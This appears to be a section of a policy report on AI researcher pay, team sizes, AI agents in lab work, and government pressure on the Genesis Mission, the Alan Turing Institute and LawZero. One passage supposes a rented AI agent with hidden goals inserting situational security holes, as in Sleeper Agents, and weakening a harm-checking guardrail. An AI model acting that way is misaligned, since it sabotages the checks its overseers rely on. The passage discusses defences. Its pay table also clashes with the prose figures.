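In 2025 Meta started a bidding war for AI researchers. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had worked at Ai2, got about $250 million over four years. The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later.

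Ordinary pay is a better guide to what a team would cost. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, on top of salary. Safety work can also pay well. OpenAI advertised $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness to plan for severe risks from its models, and in 2026 hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*).

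The amounts in the table are approximate.

| Employer and role | Pay per year |
|---|---|
| British university, postdoctoral researcher | $60,000 |
| American university, new computer science professor | $120,000 for nine months |
| AI Security Institute, technical staff | $87,000–195,000 |
| METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, top of an advertised range | $450,000 |
| OpenAI, average share award in 2025 | $1.5 million |
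| Meta, reported package for Deitke | $62 million |
| Meta, largest reported offer | up to $250 million |

The institute pays well by university standards but less than half as much as the best-paying nonprofits. Deitke's pay package alone would take 70% of its yearly budget. A public laboratory can't match such offers and shouldn't try. It can hire people who are motivated by something other than pay, and the institute has hired around a hundred of them.

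### How many people a training project needs

Published author lists give a rough idea of team size. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper (2020) has 31 authors and its GPT-4 report (2023) has about 280. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists about 200 people, and Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists more than 500. Some of these people labelled data, handled legal work or helped only briefly, so the lists overstate the size of the full-time team. But they can also leave out contractors and the people who built the data centres.

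A reasonable minimum is 200 people for a laboratory that follows the leaders and 250 for one that tries to match them. A specialised scientific model needs far fewer people. For example, the AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors.

An employee at the institute's top rate costs about $300,000 a year, including employer taxes, equipment and office space. An employee at OpenAI's rate costs around $2 million a year, assuming $500,000 for salary and overheads on top of the average share award. The next table treats each of this report's earlier estimates of R&D computing as a yearly cost.

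| Project | People | Computing | Team at public rates | Team at company rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the frontier | 250 | $3–7.5 billion | $75 million | $500 million |
| Following a year or two behind, with the best methods | 200 | $27–86 million | $60 million | $400 million |
| Leading in one science, like AlphaFold 2 | 34 | under $1 million | $10 million | $68 million |

For a frontier laboratory, computing is a tighter financial limit than salaries. Even 1,000 staff on company pay would cost $2 billion a year, less than the lowest computing estimate. A government that has agreed to spend billions on chips would be foolish to save money by paying civil service salaries, because a team that wastes a tenth of a $5 billion computing budget costs more than 250 people paid at company rates.

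Staffing limits smaller projects more than computing does. A team of 250 on company pay costs more than computing whenever the computing budget is below $500 million a year, as it is at both LawZero and EFAI. Cheaper training methods increase staff's share of total costs because they reduce only the computing bill.

Hiring also takes time, and more money can only partly speed it up. The institute needed more than two years to reach 100 technical staff, despite its exemptions and strong support from the prime minister's office. A laboratory determined to hire 250 people could go faster, since the institute was not aiming for that many. But probably only a few hundred people in the world have held senior roles in a frontier training run, and most of them own shares that give them a reason to stay.

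Reorganisations could slow a state body further. In 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished the department that had housed the institute. Computer Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warning that such a change takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models.

A non-agentic laboratory has one advantage in recruiting because it offers work the companies don't. Irving used to think that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a company, a view he now calls "a bad take". He still thinks companies are the easiest place for research that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the most capable models, but he finds that their safety teams explore a fairly narrow range of strategies. LawZero wants to avoid reinforcement learning and would have complete access to its own model, so neither exception affects it much.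 Engineers for the training run are harder to hire, since they can work with larger computing clusters elsewhere.

### Can AI agents replace some of the staff?

The leading companies already use AI to build their next models. In a letter to the prime minister on 29 November 2026, the institute said there was evidence that this is speeding up development, but that the eventual extent of the effect was highly uncertain. The prime minister read the letter out to a parliamentary committee (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

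Suppose a project would need N people without agents. If agents can do a share f of the work, and people spend a fraction r of the original time instructing and checking them, the project needs

N × (1 − f + f × r) people

With N = 250, f = 0.7 and r = 0.1, that is about 93 people. If f rises to 0.9, it is 48, and they spend almost half their time checking. These values are only illustrations, but checking soon becomes a large part of the remaining work as f rises.

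The share is probably highest for tasks with a quick automatic test, such as making training code run faster on a new chip. Apertus lost months to problems of roughly this kind, and a similar team with good agents should lose less time. The share is probably lower for the unsolved parts of Scientist AI. An agent can write software to sort training text into facts and claims, but no test yet exists for whether the sorting is right, so somebody has to judge it.

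Agents also make salaries a smaller share of a project's budget and computing a larger one, because a researcher who can try ten ideas a week instead of one needs more chips for the experiments. This favours the companies, which have more chips and can use their own best models before anyone else. As with cheaper training methods, a small laboratory gets more done but doesn't necessarily catch up.

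Using rented agents to build Scientist AI would not make the Predictor an agent. But a rented agent with unwanted goals could weaken the system meant to check it, perhaps by inserting security holes only in certain situations, as the models in *Sleeper Agents* did. A small error in the code that calculates the probability of harm could make a guardrail too lenient with one kind of action, and a reviewer reading thousands of lines might miss the error.

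The laboratory would also face commercial problems. It would be sending details of its guardrail to companies whose products the guardrail will evaluate. It would need written permission if those companies' bans on building competing models covered its work. The companies could still raise their prices or end the contract.

Open-weight agents running on the laboratory's own chips would avoid the commercial problems, but their models trail the best by several months and could also have hidden goals. The laboratory could have a model from a different developer review each agent's code, and let only people write the training objective, the harm check and the tests for both. Those are small parts of the program, so a few good engineers could write them, but the companies would want to hire the same engineers.

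## The Genesis Mission and the Alan Turing Institute: pressure toward agents and defence

A public laboratory for non-agentic AI with enough money, chips and staff may still end up building something its founders did not want. Two government programmes show how that could happen. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, uses the US Department of Energy's data and supercomputers to build both scientific models and AI agents. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, worked on health, the environment and security until a minister told it in 2025 to put defence first. Only the Turing changed its mission, since Genesis had agents and national security in its mandate from the start. LawZero has less protection against such a change than its nonprofit status suggests, because governments supply most of its money.

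### Where agents and security enter the Genesis order

Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The energy secretary must use federal scientific data to train foundation models, which are large models that researchers can adapt to many problems, and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

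A government could develop scientific foundation models without developing agents. A foundation model for one science can be as non-agentic as AlphaFold, and the Genesis Mission order also asks for predictive models and simulations. But the order includes agents that explore designs, judge experimental results and run workflows, as well as equipment for "autonomous" experiments and manufacturing. Trump gave the Department of Energy 240 days to review which federal laboratories had robots that AI could direct.

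Security is part of the platform's name, the American Science and Security Platform, and the order lists production plants and national security sites among the resources the platform will draw on. The order also sets rules for classified data, export controls, cybersecurity and user vetting. These rules limit who can use the platform, but none covers how the agents must behave or who can stop them. The Institute for Law & AI sees the order as a chance to modernise oversight of dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.

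### What Genesis has paid for so far

Genesis has a headline budget of $5 billion, and several federal agencies are contributing (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). In December 2025, 24 organisations signed agreements to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025, since updated) puts partner commitments at more than $800 million. Some of this may be donated computing and software rather than cash.

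In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the first 278 Genesis Mission projects. Its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), shows that universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19, although 157 companies are taking part in some role. All the teams get access to agent frameworks (software for building agents) and to models from industry partners.

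Twelve larger awards followed in October, worth $159 million in total, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). The average award, about $13 million, would rent 6.6 million H100-hours at $2 an hour, less than Ai2 used for Olmo 3. The full $5 billion could rent the computing for about seven training runs the size of Grok 4's, but the department has spread its awards over nearly 300 projects.

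Some of those projects are good examples of non-agentic science. A team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that researchers can train better models on it. Other projects are clearly agentic. One uses several cooperating agents to map and manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy, and another will run particle accelerators autonomously. The October announcement mostly describes what the teams will build, so it is too early to judge Genesis by its discoveries. Genesis aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy (2025)), which requires about 7% growth a year.

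The money may also come partly from other research. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

America's three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, belong to the same department. Horwath (2026) reports in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* that Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. These are less than 5% of the July projects, and they are largely civilian. But the laboratories also have classified computers and decades of weapons data. If their scientists develop a better way to simulate fusion fuel, they can easily use it for weapons research too.

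### How the Turing came to put defence first

The British government set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 and added AI to its remit in 2017. In 2024 it promised the institute £100 million for work on health, the environment and defence (UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*).

The institute was in trouble before ministers intervened. In 2024, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state research funder, found that the institute's leadership structure needed to change, and that December 93 staff signed a letter of no confidence in its leaders. In April 2025 the institute's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said it would continue only 22 of its 104 projects.

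In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that Kyle wanted defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" to come first, suggested new leadership, and made further investment depend on delivering this plan. The next month, staff complained to the Charity Commission that the institute might collapse. Gurr replied that defence should not be the "sole focus", according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*.

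In September the chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned and Kyle moved to another job. Lord Vallance, a minister, told Parliament later that month that the government was still working to deliver Kyle's plan (Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025)). The institute closed, completed or spun out 78 projects (Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*). Girolami had announced cuts of about that size three months before the letter, so Kyle probably had more influence on which projects survived than on how many.

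UKRI reviewed the institute again in 2026 and found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core".

The Alan Turing Institute's new chief executive, George Williamson, used to run the government unit that builds equipment for British spies. Stan (2026) reports in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* that Williamson has made national resilience the institute's main focus, including protecting critical systems and detecting state-backed disinformation. Williamson accepts that the institute can't match the leading companies' budgets and wants it to build smaller, nationally owned models.

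The Alan Turing Institute's October job advert, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, shows what that could involve. The successful applicant will oversee medium-scale pretraining, reinforcement learning and "agentic systems", and will work in classified settings where necessary. The salary of up to £115,000 is about a fifth below the AI Security Institute's top rate. But the advert also mentions interpretability and independent evaluation, and environmental research is still one of the institute's missions. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress".

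### Why ministers push laboratories this way

Ministers need results that voters and finance ministries can see. In his order, Trump promises to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" and requires a yearly report that covers prototypes and commercialisation. A guardrail is hard to justify this way because it succeeds when accidents don't happen. Suppose it prevents a disaster that would cost £50 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The guardrail is worth £500 million a year on average, but there is a 95% chance that the disaster wouldn't have happened during a five-year parliament even without it.

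Defence also has far more money. The US Defense Department spends about $140 billion a year on research and development, over 15 times the National Science Foundation's whole budget. Britain and its NATO allies have promised to raise defence and security spending to 5% of national income by 2035, including up to 1.5% for related investments. For Britain, 1.5% is about £45 billion a year, roughly five times UKRI's budget. When the BBC asked whether the Turing's funding would count, Downing Street replied that the 1.5% would include spending on the resilience of society. A minister can therefore probably count AI research towards the NATO target by describing it as resilience.

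The range of research that defence money supports can shrink without warning, even if a target that runs to 2035 looks steadier than an ordinary science grant. In the 1960s the Pentagon paid for much of America's basic AI research. In 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct link to a military purpose, and university AI groups soon had to justify their work in military terms.

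Defence funders also tend to favour agents. A British government defence review called for a shift towards "greater use of autonomy and artificial intelligence" as an immediate priority. Some military systems, such as one that listens for submarines, only make predictions, but armed forces also want drones that can act when their radio links fail.

Rivals' progress can change priorities even faster. In June 2026 the United States temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models, and Williamson cites the risk of losing access as a reason for Britain to build its own. Britain's October budget included £700 million of AI investment for security and sovereignty (Chapman, *UK Budget 2026*, 2026). A laboratory that refuses to build agents is an obvious candidate for funding cuts when a government fears losing access to them.

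### How a loop turns a predictor into an agent

Even if a laboratory resists all this pressure, someone can still turn its predictor into an agent without retraining it. As with the chess program, they only have to add code around the predictor. The code picks the action *a* that maximises P(goal given *a* and everything that has happened so far), carries it out, records the result and starts again.

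The Turing's new work on protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks shows how small the step from predictor to agent can be. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance that attackers control a computer at a water company. The model is only a predictor if an engineer reads that estimate and decides what to do, but if the company adds code that disconnects any computer with an estimate above 80%, the combined system can shut down pumps by itself.

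The loop can also make the predictor's errors more harmful. If 100 possible actions each have a true 50% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates have random errors of about 10 percentage points, the highest estimate will be around 75%. The program will pick that action, which is the one the predictor has overrated most. Errors that roughly cancel out over ordinary questions therefore lead to overconfident actions. This would be less of a problem with a predictor close to Bengio's ideal, because it would give less weight to unreliable evidence.

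A rule about how a laboratory trains its model is therefore not enough to keep the model from being used as an agent. The laboratory also has to control what people do with the model's answers, which is much easier if it runs the model on its own computers. A funder with a right to the weights can add the loop that turns the model into an agent.

### The case for agents and defence work

Agents may be necessary for the speed that Genesis promises. Suppose a research project spends 30% of its time on analysis and 70% on planning, laboratory work and writing. A predictor that made the analysis instant would speed up the project by only 43% (1 ÷ 0.7). Doubling the speed means halving the total time, which probably requires automating some experiments. But a good predictor can also make experiments unnecessary, as AlphaFold often does, so a laboratory can achieve part of this speedup without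 agents.

The argument for national control of AI has also grown stronger since the June block. Robert Trager of Oxford University calls AI a "core national capability" in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. His colleague Amro Awad points out that foreign cloud companies own and operate most of the computing infrastructure in Britain. Louis Mosley, who heads the British arm of Palantir, welcomed Kyle's letter because he believes Britain is in an AI arms race. Palantir sells software to the armed forces, so it could gain from the change.

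There is also a democratic argument for government influence, since elected governments have to choose between research programmes somehow. Britain's technology department told Times Higher Education that ministers should have a say in the Turing's future because it relies heavily on public money. The Turing also had a weak record. UnHerd (2025) cites criticism from researchers and former staff that it had little impact on British AI and failed to prepare the government for major developments.

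The critics mostly accept that Britain needs defence research. In Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, calls making it almost the Turing's only purpose a "perversion" of the institute's original mission. He wants a body that can give dispassionate advice on ethics and regulation. Lib Dem Voice's *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D* argues that ministers should have created or funded a separate defence institute. That would have cost more but kept the civilian programme intact. Separating the two would also suit non-agentic AI, because outsiders need to inspect a guardrail before they can trust it, and military secrecy makes that difficult.

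### Which protections work?

CERN has the strongest formal protection. Its 1953 convention states that the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. Every member state has to accept an amendment before it takes effect, so any one government can block it. If 25 governments each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be only 7%, compared with 81% for two governments.

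But CERN's clause has survived partly because particle physics now has few military uses. The European Space Agency's convention similarly limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes", but in November 2025 its members backed a satellite programme for security and defence without amending the convention, interpreting peaceful purposes as able to include defence. Governments could reinterpret a civilian clause for AI in the same way, especially if they classed the work as resilience.

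A clause limiting a laboratory to civilian work also doesn't exclude agents, since the laboratory can build them for hospitals or shops. CERN's duty to publish would be a problem for Scientist AI, whose weights may not be safe to release.

An independent board protects an institute from government pressure less than other sources of funding do. The Alan Turing Institute is a charity with its own trustees, and the government called it independent even while telling it what to work on. The trustees could have refused, but would have risked losing the money that paid most of the staff. The institute's leaders reportedly told staff that health and environmental work might continue with non-government money, though they later stressed the government's priorities.

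Funding from several countries helps only if they want different things. Canada and Germany are NATO members with the same 5% defence spending target, and both want more control over AI, so they could easily push a laboratory in the same direction at the same time.

A charter is useful if the laboratory's own leaders can't cancel it. In 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, removed its own ban on developing AI for weapons. A binding charter would define the forbidden work, require outside consent for any change, and give someone the right to enforce it in court. It could also send the laboratory's money and model weights to another nonprofit if the laboratory broke the rules, a provision similar to one in the gift agreement behind the UCLA professorship.

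### How well protected is LawZero?

LawZero's nonprofit structure is meant to insulate it from market and government pressures. It frees LawZero from shareholders who expect a profit, but not from customers who want a lenient guardrail. It offers very little protection from governments, as the Turing's experience shows. LawZero depends on two governments for most of its money, and BetaKit reports that Solomon, the Canadian minister, wants the next generation of AI built "on Canadian terms". A later minister could decide that this means a national agent, or a guardrail for military drones, and make the next payment conditional on it.

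LawZero is in a better position than the Turing in some ways. It has one clear project, while the Turing had 104 and struggled to explain what they had in common. The governments are also paying largely for Bengio and the researchers he attracts. Many of those researchers would probably leave if LawZero became a defence contractor, though this protection depends on Bengio staying in charge.

A charter for LawZero would need careful wording, because a complete ban on agents would block Bengio's own plan to build one later from an honest predictor. The charter could forbid training that rewards a model for its effects on the world, and allow an agent only after independent experts had tested the Predictor and its guardrail. On defence, it could allow work that protects hospitals and power grids from attack, forbid work on weapons, and leave unclear cases to an outside panel.

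The funding agreements matter as much as the charter. LawZero should ask both governments for fixed payments over several years, which the governments could stop for fraud or failure to do the agreed research, but not because LawZero refused new work. It should also publish the agreements and keep a reserve. A reserve of $36 million would cover a year's costs for the 180 staff in the earlier budget estimate, so LawZero could refuse a minister's demand and still pay its researchers while it looked for other funders.
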